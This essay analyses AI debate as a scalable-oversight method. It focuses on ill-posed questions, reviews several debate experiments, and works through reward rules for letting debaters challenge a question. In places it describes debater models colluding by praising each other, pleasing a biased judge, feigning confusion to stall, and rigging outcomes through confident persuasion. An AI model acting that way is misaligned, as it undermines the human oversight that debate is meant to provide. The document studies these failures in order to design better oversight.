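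Radharapu and colleagues similarly found that the share of ties hardly changed when they replaced the debaters but kept the judge. Their judges also often favoured saving the most lives in moral dilemmas, and tended to answer "no" when scientific evidence was mixed, as with the question of whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. Step 4 of the argument therefore needs a correction. When there is no right answer, the verdict may depend on what the judge believed before the debate as well as on the debaters' persuasive skill.

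### Letting the judge report 50%

One reply is that judges don't have to pick one answer. They could divide 100% between the two, as they did in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, and give each 50% when the question is bad. Both debaters would then receive the same reward, so training would favour neither.

Reporting 50% would limit the damage, but the number doesn't show why a judge chose it. Suppose three judges all report 50%. The first has to say whether a coin under a cup shows heads, which lifting the cup would settle. The second has counted every hair on a man's head and still can't say whether he is bald, because he is a borderline case. The third has to say whether the largest prime is odd. This judge shouldn't report 50%, because there is no largest prime, so the probability that one exists and is odd is zero, and so is the probability that one exists and is even. But the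 form requires the two probabilities to add up to 100%. The first judge should ask for more evidence, the second should describe the man's hair, and the third should withdraw the question.

Irving and colleagues treat two of these cases as one. They want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. Their example is Alice arguing that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. But Alice could be right about that even if she knew everything about both places. On Chang's view, she should say that neither destination is better, which is a claim about the destinations rather than an admission of ignorance.

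Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, similarly use a single scale from 0 to 1 for both how likely a claim is to be true and how true it is. They also show that 50% can be the winning answer to a well-posed question. In their simplified model of debate, each debater states a number and then reveals one fact per turn. The debater whose number is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

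Suppose three coins lie under three cups, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Each debater has two turns. One uses them to lift two cups, and the other wastes them on irrelevant facts. The third coin could still make the total odd or even, so the judge stays at 50%. Both debaters therefore do best by answering 50%, although the question has a definite answer that one more turn would reveal.

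Kovařík and Carey mention the alternative of letting the judge ignore suspicious or uninformative debates. That would keep some ill-posed questions out of training. But a debater that is likely to lose would score better if the judge ignored the debate, or if it ended at 50%, than if it received a penalty, so it would have an incentive to confuse the judge about good questions as well.

### Whether the errors cancel out

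Another reply is that bad verdicts are only noise. Irving and colleagues note that a model trained on a judge's answers can improve on its training data only by removing random errors. If a judge in effect picks at random on ill-posed questions, each answer wins about half the time, and over many debates training pushes the model equally toward both answers.

In the example with 100 questions, the 70 well-posed ones would still favour the truth by 59.5 debates to 10.5, a margin of 49. The 30 ill-posed ones would split 15 to 15 and have no overall effect on the answers. But if the judge preferred one of the two answers to each ill-posed question and chose it 80% of the time, the split would be 24 to 6, and training would favour the judge's preferred wrong answers by 18 debates.

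Real judges seem closer to this second case. Carro and colleagues had their judge decide each question many times, with different debaters. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question agreed when the debaters wrote simultaneously, and 85.9% when they took turns. If these figures give the share of verdicts for the more popular side, random verdicts would average only about 58% and 61%. Some of this consistency is harmless, because the collection included moral scenarios that their writers considered fairly clear.

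Adding judges wouldn't remove a preference they share. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one defence against judges who believe what they want to hear, and it works well when judges make different mistakes. But suppose each judge has a 60% chance of voting that the traveller dies. A panel of 11 independent judges would reach that verdict about 75% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. If the question has no right answer, the larger panel's consistency reflects only the judges' slight shared preference, even though it looks like knowledge.

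Even if judges' preferences between answers were perfectly random, judges could still reward bad tactics. If they favor debaters that sound certain, sounding certain helps a debater on either side. The rewards for arguing "survives" and "dies" would cancel out, but the rewards for sounding certain would add up.

### What people can learn from both sides

Another possible defense of assigned debates is that they produce good arguments. A person who reads the best case for each answer may understand the teletransporter problem better, even if the verdict is worthless. Lawyers and philosophy students argue assigned positions for the same reason.

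Experiments suggest that models can write a respectable case for a side they wouldn't have chosen. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments that another model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat more often rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence, although debaters won less often when they argued against their beliefs. In the tests by Radharapu and colleagues, the scores for opposing cases differed by an average of only 1.13 points out of 10.

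This is a good reason to let people read assigned debates. It is a weaker reason to train models on the verdicts, because the reward depends on who won, not on what the reader learned. Debaters with assigned sides also tend to leave out anything that counts equally against both. Barnes and colleagues could change their physics questions when they noticed flaws in them, but a model in training gets no reward for reporting such a flaw.

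### Which questions the theorems cover

Theorists can reply that they never made any claims about ill-posed questions. Kovařík and Carey begin by assigning every possible answer a distance from the truth, and they call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is always at distance zero when both debaters play as well as possible.

In their simplified model, this depends on the length of the debate. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. If it depends on even one more fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, suppose the question is whether all of a machine's bolts are sound, and they are. The honest debater has to show the judge every bolt, while its opponent only has to avoid helping.

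A longer debate can't fix an ill-posed question. There is no largest prime, so if "odd" and "even" are the only permitted answers about it, the winner must be wrong. Kovařík and Carey list the permitted answers among the things a debate's designer controls. In their terms, the fault is in the design, and neither the judge nor the debaters can correct it.

They also offer a warning sign that doesn't require an answer key. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. The second-speaker advantage that Carro and colleagues found is one such sign. However, a developer can't tell from this sign whether the question was bad or the debate was too short.

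*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower set of questions. One debater, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question and splits her answer into smaller claims. The other, Bob, can either pick one of these claims for further debate or show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses. They repeat this until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

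In the paper's example, a claim is true if most published studies support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of finding an error. If Alice says that only 50 studies support the claim, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to 2%.

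The stability condition rules out arguments like the second one. Each smaller claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The argument's fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the argument from 66 studies, each study gets a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the argument from 50, each gets a weight of 1, so *ρ* is 50. Alice loses if *ρ* exceeds a limit that everyone knows in advance.

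If Alice's original answer is wrong and the debate has *d* levels, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With a limit of *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch her 95% of the time. If each claim divided into 99, checking every claim could mean judging nearly a million.

The condition would exclude some bad philosophical arguments, such as the argument that nobody ever goes bald. If Alice started with a man who has 100,000 hairs and made a separate claim for each hair he lost, one false claim would ruin the argument, and *ρ* would be 100,000. She might get around the condition by stating the whole series as a single general claim.

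Stability doesn't make a question well-posed. The protocol lets participants reject a bad way of dividing the question, but not the question itself. The mathematics also counts any correct answer other than "yes" as "no", so "Is there a largest prime, and is it odd?" would get a "no" that doesn't show which assumption failed.

The guarantee also requires everyone to agree at the start on the rule for combining the smaller claims, such as "the claim is true if most of the studies support it". This requirement matters more for philosophy. Parfit and Olson already agree about whether the traveller's memories, character and living body continue, and a judge could check all three answers against the story. They disagree about how those answers bear on whether the traveller survives, which the protocol assumes they have already settled.

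## Letting debaters choose their own answers

A debater that thinks its assigned answer is confused can't say so without giving up its side. An obvious remedy is to let it choose its own answer. Such an open debate can take three forms, which differ in what a debater may say about the teletransporter.

- One debater picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. If the first picks "survives", the second must argue for "dies", whatever it thinks.
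- Both debaters pick from a fixed list. They may both pick "survives", but neither can call the question empty unless the person who wrote the list included that option.
- Both debaters write their own answers. One of them could write that nothing in the story settles the matter, and explain why.

Only the last form lets a debater reject the question on its own initiative. It also matters whether the opponent may agree. Suppose one debater could write "the question is empty" and the other still had to oppose it. If Parfit is right, the opponent would have to defend a falsehood, just as it might in an assigned debate.

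### One debater chooses and the other opposes

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) introduced the first of these forms in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They called the debater that chooses its answer the "protagonist". They compared this form with open consultancy, where a single consultant argues for the answer it prefers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. The questions came from nine datasets on subjects such as reading comprehension, mathematics and logic, and each had two possible answers.

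The researchers reused debates in which they had assigned both sides, so no debater in this experiment chose what to argue. They asked the model each question directly, then labeled the debater who had been assigned the model's answer as the protagonist. This took fewer resources than running new debates, but it can't show how a model behaves when its context shows that it chose the answer itself.

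The model's own answer was right for 88% of questions about a text the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions with no hidden text, and 71% of questions with images. In open consultancy, judges tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges did a little worse than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right and much better when it was wrong.

That trade is less favourable than it sounds, because the protagonist was usually right. On the questions with no hidden text, it was right 84% of the time, so a judge that lost one point of accuracy when the protagonist was right would have to gain 5.25 points when it was wrong to keep the same overall accuracy. The equivalent gain is about 7.3 points for questions with a hidden text and 2.4 for those with images. Open consultancy produced more accurate judgments than open debate when there was a hidden text.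 On the other questions, the two methods were about equal with the strongest judge, and consultancy was better with weaker ones. Kenton and colleagues still considered the result encouraging for debate, because a judge that accepts a model's mistakes during training will reinforce them.

The team also left business ethics questions out of one collection, as earlier researchers had done, because they lacked clearly correct and incorrect answers. Some ambiguous questions remained. The team read 12 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong on TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it in the way that suited its answer. An honest debater could have replied that the question had two readings, but it could not choose that as its answer.

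Kenton and colleagues suggested that future experiments let both debaters choose their answers, even if they choose the same one. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* gives a practical reason to try this. It describes a project in which people who couldn't program judged questions about code with help from language models. The team abandoned the project in that form, mainly because it couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. If the dishonest debater argues badly, a judge can do well without having learned to resist a skilled one.

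### Verdicts in which both debaters win or both lose

Elasky and Nakasako published an experiment in February 2026 in which all the debaters chose their own positions. In one format, two debaters each wrote a solution to the same problem and then argued for two rounds, speaking at the same time. A weaker judge could accept either solution, both or neither.

The judge of an assigned debate cannot give a verdict of "both" or "neither". If those verdicts were allowed, a judge persuaded by Parfit could reject both "survives" and "dies", and neither debater would earn a reward for defending an answer to an empty question. On a pluralistic question, the judge could accept both answers.

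The experiment used programming tasks, which the researchers checked with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as the judge. The researchers compared debate with two other conditions. In one, two consultants each defended a solution without responding to each other, and in the other, the judge saw the two solutions without any speeches. The researchers also ran versions with a single solution, where a critic discussed it in the debate and nobody challenged it in the consultancy.

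Debate produced less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won in one. Removing the speeches left accuracy unchanged or improved it in nearly every condition. The judge benefited from seeing the stronger models' solutions, but the arguments had no measurable benefit.

Debate's only win over consultancy came on the ARC-AGI puzzles, in the setup with one solution and a critic. GPT-5-mini wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the best, and the judge was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for consultancy. Picking the best of four speeches generally helped debate more than consultancy on these puzzles, but not on the programming tasks. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that training might therefore help debaters too, but they call this speculative.

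### Why the judge accepted wrong answers

Debate did the most harm when neither solution was correct. On the programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge's verdicts in these rounds were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after two consultancies. Across all rounds with these tasks and models, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancies and 30% when it saw only the solutions.

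Elasky and Nakasako explain that the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. They compared each verdict with the one the judge gave without speeches. Consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes were for the worse, so debate made about 16 of every 100 verdicts worse and improved about five.

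The explanation doesn't quite fit the figures, though it is plausible. A judge who thought that exactly one of two wrong solutions was right would accept 50% of the solutions in those rounds. An acceptance rate as high as 90% suggests that the judge often accepted both. Elasky and Nakasako report preliminary evidence of a bias towards "both correct", and warn that it may account for much of the difference between debate and consultancy.

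GPT-5-mini's two solutions were both correct in 82% of the programming rounds, so a judge that always accepted both would have been right that often. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, both were correct in 44% of rounds. For the Qwen debaters, the figures were 67% on programming and only 6% on the puzzles. When most solutions are correct, a better way of judging them can improve only slightly on accepting them all, so Elasky and Nakasako consider the ARC-AGI results a better guide to what debate could do.

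Programming also differs from philosophy in that two quite different programs can both be correct, so a judge can accept both without contradicting itself. A judge that accepts both "the traveller survives" and "the traveller dies" needs to explain how both can be true, for example by distinguishing two senses of "survives". The experiment didn't test whether judges can do this.

### Ambiguous programming tasks

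Some of the answers marked wrong in these experiments weren't clearly wrong. Early in their work, Elasky and Nakasako found that 208 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used programming benchmark, had ambiguous specifications, and 171 had broken tests. Fixing these problems raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. The debates helped reveal the problems, because models that disagreed about whose program was right often pointed to a real ambiguity in the task.

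For a later paper, Elasky and colleagues had AI models review every task again, and this time the review marked 552 as ambiguous. Three of the tasks show how a programming problem can go wrong in ways that resemble a bad philosophical question:

- One task asks for a series as long as the number of days in a date range, counting both end dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test expects nine. Both debaters followed the description, the judge accepted both programs, and the test failed them.
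- Another asks for a chart of several products' sales with shading to show how much they vary. It doesn't say whether each product should have its own shaded band or the chart should have one band around the average. The two debaters chose different readings, and the tests assumed separate bands.
- In the third, the test requires three files with the same name in one place, which no real file system allows. Both debaters wrote sensible programs that gave the files different names, and the test marked both wrong.

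The chart has two defensible answers. The test for the file names assumes that a program could produce something impossible, so it has a false presupposition, like the question about the largest prime.

Elasky and colleagues now attribute the 90% figure to ambiguous specifications and faulty tests rather than to an inherent weakness of debate. It is hard to tell how much this explains, because the February account says the experiment used a cleaned version of the benchmark, while the later paper says the figure came from the original. The count of 552 may also be too high, since the team checked the AI reviewer against a stronger model on only five debates. But if many of the "wrong" programs were reasonable responses to unclear instructions, the 11% partly measures disagreement between the judge and a bad test.

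The debaters were also less free than the phrase "choose their own positions" suggests, because they could write any program they liked but had to submit one. A debater could say in a speech that the specification had two readings, but the judge could still only accept or reject the code. An open debate about philosophy would have to allow "this question has two readings" as an answer.

Elasky and colleagues revised the task or its tests in 768 cases, left 368 tasks unchanged, and removed four because they couldn't resolve the ambiguity without changing the problem. They would presumably have removed the teletransporter question for the same reason.

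### A critic that may agree

In their main experiment, Elasky and colleagues used one proposer and a critic that could agree with it, so neither had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. This let the critic check the proposer's answer instead of arguing for an assigned side.

They tested five pairs of models on competitive-programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Compared with open consultancy, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

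In one programming problem, for example, the task is to produce a tree, a branching diagram made of points called nodes, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is five, but the proposer's program also accepted totals of three and four. Without a critic, the judge mostly reran the examples from the problem and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge built its own example, saw that the critic was right and rejected the program.

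The improvement depended on the set-up. In one of the successful pairs, it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, and to 3.3 when they instead used a stronger judge. In the three successful pairs, almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts.

The critic's freedom to agree had a cost. The percentages below, calculated from the published results, show how often it endorsed the proposer's solution.

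| Debaters and task | When the solution was right | When the solution was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 97% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programming | 95% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 84% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programming | 96% | 53% |

Most of these critics rarely objected to a correct solution, so they hadn't simply learned to object to everything. But they missed between a fifth and a half of the wrong ones. The proposer and the critic were the same model, and a model that makes a mistake when writing a solution may easily make it again when checking one. Agreement between two such debaters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. For the same reason, a model that accepted the teletransporter question as posed might fail to object when its copy did too.

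### Training debaters that write their own answers

The models in these experiments were told to debate but weren't trained on the verdicts. Free choice matters more in training, because a model can't learn to give better answers if the experimenter always supplies its answers. In the 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the generator learned from verdicts on its own solutions. But it was the only player really free to choose its position, because the critic's reward still favoured objecting.

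In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, used a cheaper method that imitates the pressure of such training without changing the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted whichever of several solutions the judge scored highest. They could make the critic more selective in the same way.

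On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's approval alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no significant further improvement. A rebuttal from the proposer helped on programming and grid puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

If these results hold up, much of the benefit comes from having a critic examine the answer, whether or not the critic is trying hard to win. Designers might then lose little by letting the critic agree with the answer. But the experiment's main analysis used only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment says the experiment can't settle whether stronger critics help. It also can't show whether a model would learn a trick that fools the judge on many questions, because it optimised the answers to each question separately.

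### When both debaters give the same answer

In a zero-sum game, letting debaters choose their own answers is a problem when both are right. GPT-5-mini's two programs were both correct in 82% of rounds, so a rule that always named one winner would have penalised a correct debater at least that often. If both debaters say that the teletransporter question is empty, the judge has little left to compare except their reasons and style. A debater might then invent a disagreement to have a way to win.

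Rewarding each debater whenever the judge accepts their answer removes that penalty, but it also removes the incentive to look for mistakes. Suppose each accepted answer earns one point. If Alice notices a flaw in Bob's answer, exposing it earns her nothing and may make the judge suspicious of hers. They both do better by praising each other's work. This collusion doesn't require a secret agreement, because two copies of a model can each learn that a friendly opponent raises their score.

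The zero-sum rule that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 guards against debaters trading favours across debates. They argue that remembering earlier debates wouldn't change the best way to play, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. Alice can't benefit from going easy on Bob today in return for a favour tomorrow. This argument doesn't apply when both debaters can win.

A compromise would be to award no points when the debaters agree, and otherwise to give the winner one point and take one from the loser. If a critic thinks it has a probability *p* of persuading the judge that a solution is wrong, objecting earns it *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average. It should therefore object when *p* is above one-half and agree when *p* is below. This leads the critic to agree with good answers and attack bad ones if the judge is reliable, but to attack whatever the judge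 already dislikes if the judge is biased.

The compromise also gives debaters little reason to offer a correct third answer, because if both explain why a question is empty, neither gets a reward. A debater that expects to lose can avoid the penalty by giving an answer so cautious that its opponent doesn't oppose it. "It depends what you mean" is sometimes the best answer, as James's campers found, but this rule would also protect a debater that said it to avoid working out a better one.

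### From programs to philosophical questions

All the experiments that let debaters choose their own answers used problems with ground truth. The 11% result concerns tasks where neither debater wrote a correct program, though presumably somebody could have. The correct response to an ill-posed question is to reject it, and none of these experiments tested whether a debater would do so or whether a judge would reward it. Elasky and colleagues describe even the step from code and puzzles to "fuzzier" tasks, such as designing experiments, as a hypothesis.

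Extending this approach to philosophy will probably be hard. The judge in the tree problem could test the critic's objection on a tree with three nodes, but nobody can test a claim about survival that way. Debaters may also use their freedom to choose answers that please the judge. The models that Carro and colleagues tested in 2025 often abandoned their own beliefs when they had a description of the judge, and a model trained on verdicts could learn the judge's preferences without a description.

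The ambiguities in BigCodeBench are more encouraging. The models pointed them out while debating something else, with no reward for improving the questions, and people could often confirm them by rereading the task. An objection that a philosophical question has two readings may be just as easy to confirm once someone has stated both. Parfit's claim that the teletransporter question is empty is harder to confirm, because a judge who understands it perfectly may still need to decide whether people have souls.

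## Letting debaters challenge the question

A debater that notices something wrong with the question usually has instructions to continue anyway. Carro and colleagues told their AI debaters that they were "not allowed to concede or abandon" the assigned statement. Michael and colleagues went further, telling their AI debaters in the prompt that the question "has a single correct answer". A model that believed this would have to treat "Is the largest prime odd or even?" as a sound question, even though there is no largest prime.

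Dropping these instructions is easy, but deciding when a judge should reward a debater for rejecting the question is harder. Several published rules designed for other problems help with this decision.

### Admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues worried about questions that are too hard to settle in a debate, either because the debaters don't know the answer or because showing it would take too long. If judges rewarded only definite answers, debaters would respond to these questions with misleading answers that nobody could tell from true ones, so Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward justified admissions of ignorance.

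If Alice says that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, Bob can defeat this argument by naming an advantage of Bali that nothing in Alaska offsets. For instance, if the traveller mainly wants to swim in a warm sea, it doesn't matter that glaciers and temples are hard to compare.

A second example shows how debaters could test a claim of ignorance. Suppose they are debating who would win a board game with perfect play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says the game would go on too long to tell who would win. The two then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay him. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. If he doesn't, Alice was right to admit ignorance.

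Alice can't justify her ignorance just by showing that some games are very long. Mathematicians have constructed games of Go that last more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games rarely last more than 400, and Irving and colleagues treat the very long ones as unimportant. Flaws in a question can be unimportant in the same way. The word "bald" has no sharp boundary, but a man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line, so the word's vagueness is no reason to reject the question of whether he is bald.

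Irving and colleagues also describe a "balance issue". Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that we can't know anything for certain. Developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance too often, but might not notice if they did so too rarely. If Alice answers confidently when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob can't win by pointing this out, the debate looks like any other.

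Letting debaters challenge the question would create the same difficulty, but letting them admit ignorance can't replace it. "I don't know whether the largest prime is odd" is true, but it suggests that there is something to find out, although there is no largest prime.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on how well people judge debates, comes closer to letting an AI system set a question aside. If a question turns on a disagreement between people, the system can choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. But this isn't always possible. A driver whose brakes have failed has to dodge left or right around an obstacle, even if "Which way is better?" is a poor question.

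### Which answer is better

A debater can also mislead a judge without saying anything false. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters in their experiments with physics problems often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made true claims about the pieces. Suppose a debater argues that a cold remedy works because nearly everyone who took it recovered within two weeks. That may be true, but most people recover from a cold within two weeks anyway. If the next round can address only whether the claim is true, the opponent can't object that it fails to show the remedy works.

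The team later added meta-debate, a round about how the arguments bear on the answers. At each stage, the debaters could also argue about which answer was better, given the questions and answers in that round. This let the opponent agree that the patients recovered but argue that their recovery was no evidence for the remedy.

Meta-debate could bring out part of Parfit's view of the teletransporter. A debater could accept everything its opponent says about the traveller's body and memories, then argue that none of it makes "survives" a better answer than "dies". But the meta-debate is still about which answer is better, so a debater that thinks neither is better gains nothing by saying so.

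The team also began asking judges which answer was better instead of whether claims were true. One reason was the disagreement between Russell and Strawson over whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false. Under the new rules, debaters answered smaller questions as the debate went on, and each could propose an alternative to its opponent's answer. If one of these questions was whether the King of France is bald, a debater could reply that France has no king. A judge can see that this reply is better than yes or no without having a theory of presupposition.

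This rule allows corrective answers within the debate, but debaters need the same freedom with the main question. If they can only answer "odd" or "even", asking which answer is better is no improvement on asking which is true. Kovařík and Carey also describe debaters as arguing that their own answer is the better one. In their model, however, both debaters generate their answers, and the question must still have a true answer.

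Which answer is better also depends on what the answer is for. A judge who doesn't know why someone is asking may choose the more satisfying answer, which is usually a firm "yes" rather than an explanation of why the question is confused.

### No published rule for dissolution

No published rule for AI debate appears to let a debater win by dissolving the question, which means withdrawing or replacing it. The closest proposal is a reader's comment on the account by Barnes and colleagues. The commenter thinks people often can't resolve a debate because the question contains a vague definition, and gives the example "Are viruses alive?" Viruses have genes and evolve, but they can't reproduce without a host cell. The commenter says people have dealt with the question by understanding complications like these and giving up the need to classify viruses as alive or not.

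The commenter suggests allowing this as an outcome of a debate, but mentions two drawbacks. If judges count it as a tie, many debates may end in ties from which they learn little. It may also fail for questions about what to do, because someone who decides that "right" is too vague to settle which of two actions is right still has to choose between them.

Another reader asked why the two debaters had to defend a claim and its denial, and a reply confirmed that they could defend any two claims. An experimenter could therefore assign one debater "The traveller survives" and the other "This question has no answer as it stands", without changing any other rule. No published experiment seems to have tried this.

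### Calling a question unclear to avoid it

Designers have good reason to be wary of a rule that lets debaters challenge the question, because debaters already complain about questions to avoid answering them. In one of Barnes and colleagues' early physics debates, an honest debater asked whether an iceberg of uneven density would leave the water level unchanged when it melted. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and then put a new question to the honest one. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was only pretending not to understand, to gain time and take control of the discussion. In other debates, dishonest debaters said that a question wasn't specified well enough to answer.

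These complaints were about questions the honest debater asked during the debate. If the rules also let debaters challenge the main question, a losing debater would have an obvious reason to complain about it too. It could usually find something to object to, since most questions are slightly ambiguous.

Cross-examination, which means questioning a saved copy of a debater, gives some protection. Barnes and colleagues imagine asking a debater whether it accepts a claim, *C*. The debater replies that the claim "is framed in the wrong way" and isn't really true or false. They conclude that the debater "shouldn't be able to use" *C* later, because its opponent could show the judge this reply. They expected cross-examination to prevent such use and didn't write a separate rule against it.

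This works against a debater that calls a claim meaningless when its opponent asks about it but relies on it later. It doesn't hurt an honest challenger, since a debater who thinks that "survives" and "dies" both misdescribe the case won't want to rely on either. But it doesn't stop a dishonest challenger who keeps saying that the question is unclear. Barnes and colleagues also worried that a dishonest debater could force a draw by delaying the debate or creating confusion, and a vague challenge would be a good way to do this.

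### When a challenge pays

A simple model gives some idea of how good the judge would have to be for debaters to challenge only bad questions. The numbers are invented, and the rules are as follows.

- Each debater either gives one of the two offered answers or challenges the question.
- The winner receives 1 and the loser 0. If both do the same thing, they receive 0.5 each.
- If only one debater challenges, the judge accepts the challenge with probability *f* when the question is sound and with probability *t* when it is ill-posed. The challenger wins if the judge accepts, and the opponent wins if not.

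The rewards always add up to 1, so one debater can gain only at the other's expense. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that debate depends on this property and that seemingly helpful changes may break it. Splitting the reward keeps the property intact. Draws needn't be a sign of failure. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that they will be common between strong debaters if honesty is the winning strategy, because a debater that disagreed with a true statement would lose.

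Suppose the question is sound and Alice and Bob both know the answer. If Bob gives it, Alice receives 0.5 for giving the same answer and expects *f* for challenging the question. If Bob challenges the question, Alice expects 1 − *f* for answering and receives 0.5 for also challenging. Either way, she does better to answer if *f* is below 0.5.

If the question is ill-posed and both debaters know it, the same calculation applies with *t* in place of *f*, so they challenge when *t* is above 0.5. Alice can't count on doing better by picking whichever offered answer the judge prefers, because Bob can pick it too, and then each receives 0.5 again.

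The rule is easier to abuse when Alice doesn't know the answer. Suppose the question is sound, Bob knows the answer and gives it, and Alice can only guess between the two. Half the time she guesses correctly and receives 0.5. The other half she is wrong, and Bob beats wrong answers 85% of the time, so she wins only 15% of those debates. Her expected reward for guessing is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.325.

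She does better to challenge whenever *f* is above 0.325. Judges therefore have to be stricter with bad challenges than they would if both debaters were informed. The table shows the results for four judges.

| Judge | *f* | *t* | Sound question, both know the answer | Ill-posed question, both know it is | Sound question, Alice is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 0.2 | 0.7 | Both answer | Both challenge | Alice guesses |
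| Strict | 0.2 | 0.4 | Both answer | Both answer | Alice guesses |
| Unable to tell | 0.4 | 0.4 | Both answer | Both answer | Alice challenges |
| Easily persuaded | 0.6 | 0.8 | Both challenge | Both challenge | Alice challenges |

Only the first judge produces the right behaviour in every column. The third judge is the most worrying because it rewards challenges only moderately often and so might seem balanced. Under this judge, debaters who know that a question is ill-posed don't say so, and debaters who don't know the answer to a well-posed question claim that it is ill-posed.

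Debaters have more reason to challenge harder questions. If Alice has probability *p* of answering correctly, her expected reward for trying is 0.15 + 0.35*p*. With ten equally likely answers, *p* is 0.1 and her expected reward is 0.185, so she would challenge even if the judge accepted only one bad challenge in five. Philosophical questions often allow many answers, so they would need an especially careful judge.

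Two copies of the same model may be equally ignorant, which changes the result. If both are guessing, each can expect 0.5, so Alice gains from challenging only if *f* is above 0.5. But *f* will probably be higher in these debates, because Bob can't give the answer to show that one exists.

A penalty for failed challenges would help. Suppose an unsuccessful challenger loses 0.15 to its opponent, so the rewards still add up to 1. If *f* is 0.4, a bad challenge is now worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.31, and Alice does better to guess. But the penalty also discourages good challenges. Challenging an ill-posed question is now worthwhile only if *t* is above about 0.57, instead of 0.5.

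Developers could estimate *f* by having debaters challenge questions with known answers. They could estimate *t* with questions whose defects they can prove, such as the one about the largest prime, but judges might do much worse on Parfit's club or the teletransporter. Both numbers would change during training, as debaters learned which complaints a judge tends to accept. The model also assumes that debaters can recognise an ill-posed question, which current AI models often fail to do.

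### What a challenger should have to show

Making judges stricter lowers *f* but also tends to lower *t*. A better rule would require challengers to provide something that is easy to produce when the question is bad and hard to produce when it is good. Three requirements seem to do this.

1. **Name the defect.** "The question is unclear" isn't enough. The challenger has to identify the false assumption, the word with two meanings or the missing detail, so that the opponent has a definite claim to attack.
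2. **Show that both offered answers depend on it.** If the defect affects only one of them, the challenger has found an objection to that answer and should defend the other.
3. **Supply a better question.** It should address what the person asking wanted to know, and the challenger should be able to say how someone could go about answering it.

A challenge to the question about the largest prime passes easily, because both answers assume that a largest prime exists and Euclid's proof shows that none does. A better question is whether there are infinitely many primes.

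A challenge to the question of whether digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of pi is odd or even fails the second requirement. The challenger could object that the digit may never be calculated, but neither answer depends on anyone being able to calculate it. A challenge to the question of whether the hairless man is bald fails the same requirement, because "He is bald" doesn't depend on where we draw the line between bald and not bald.

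The third requirement does the most to stop vague complaints. Attacking a position is often easier than defending one, an imbalance Barnes and colleagues knew from American policy debate. They wanted both sides to make a constructive argument, so that neither could win only by finding fault. A challenger that must propose its own question gives the opponent something to criticise too.

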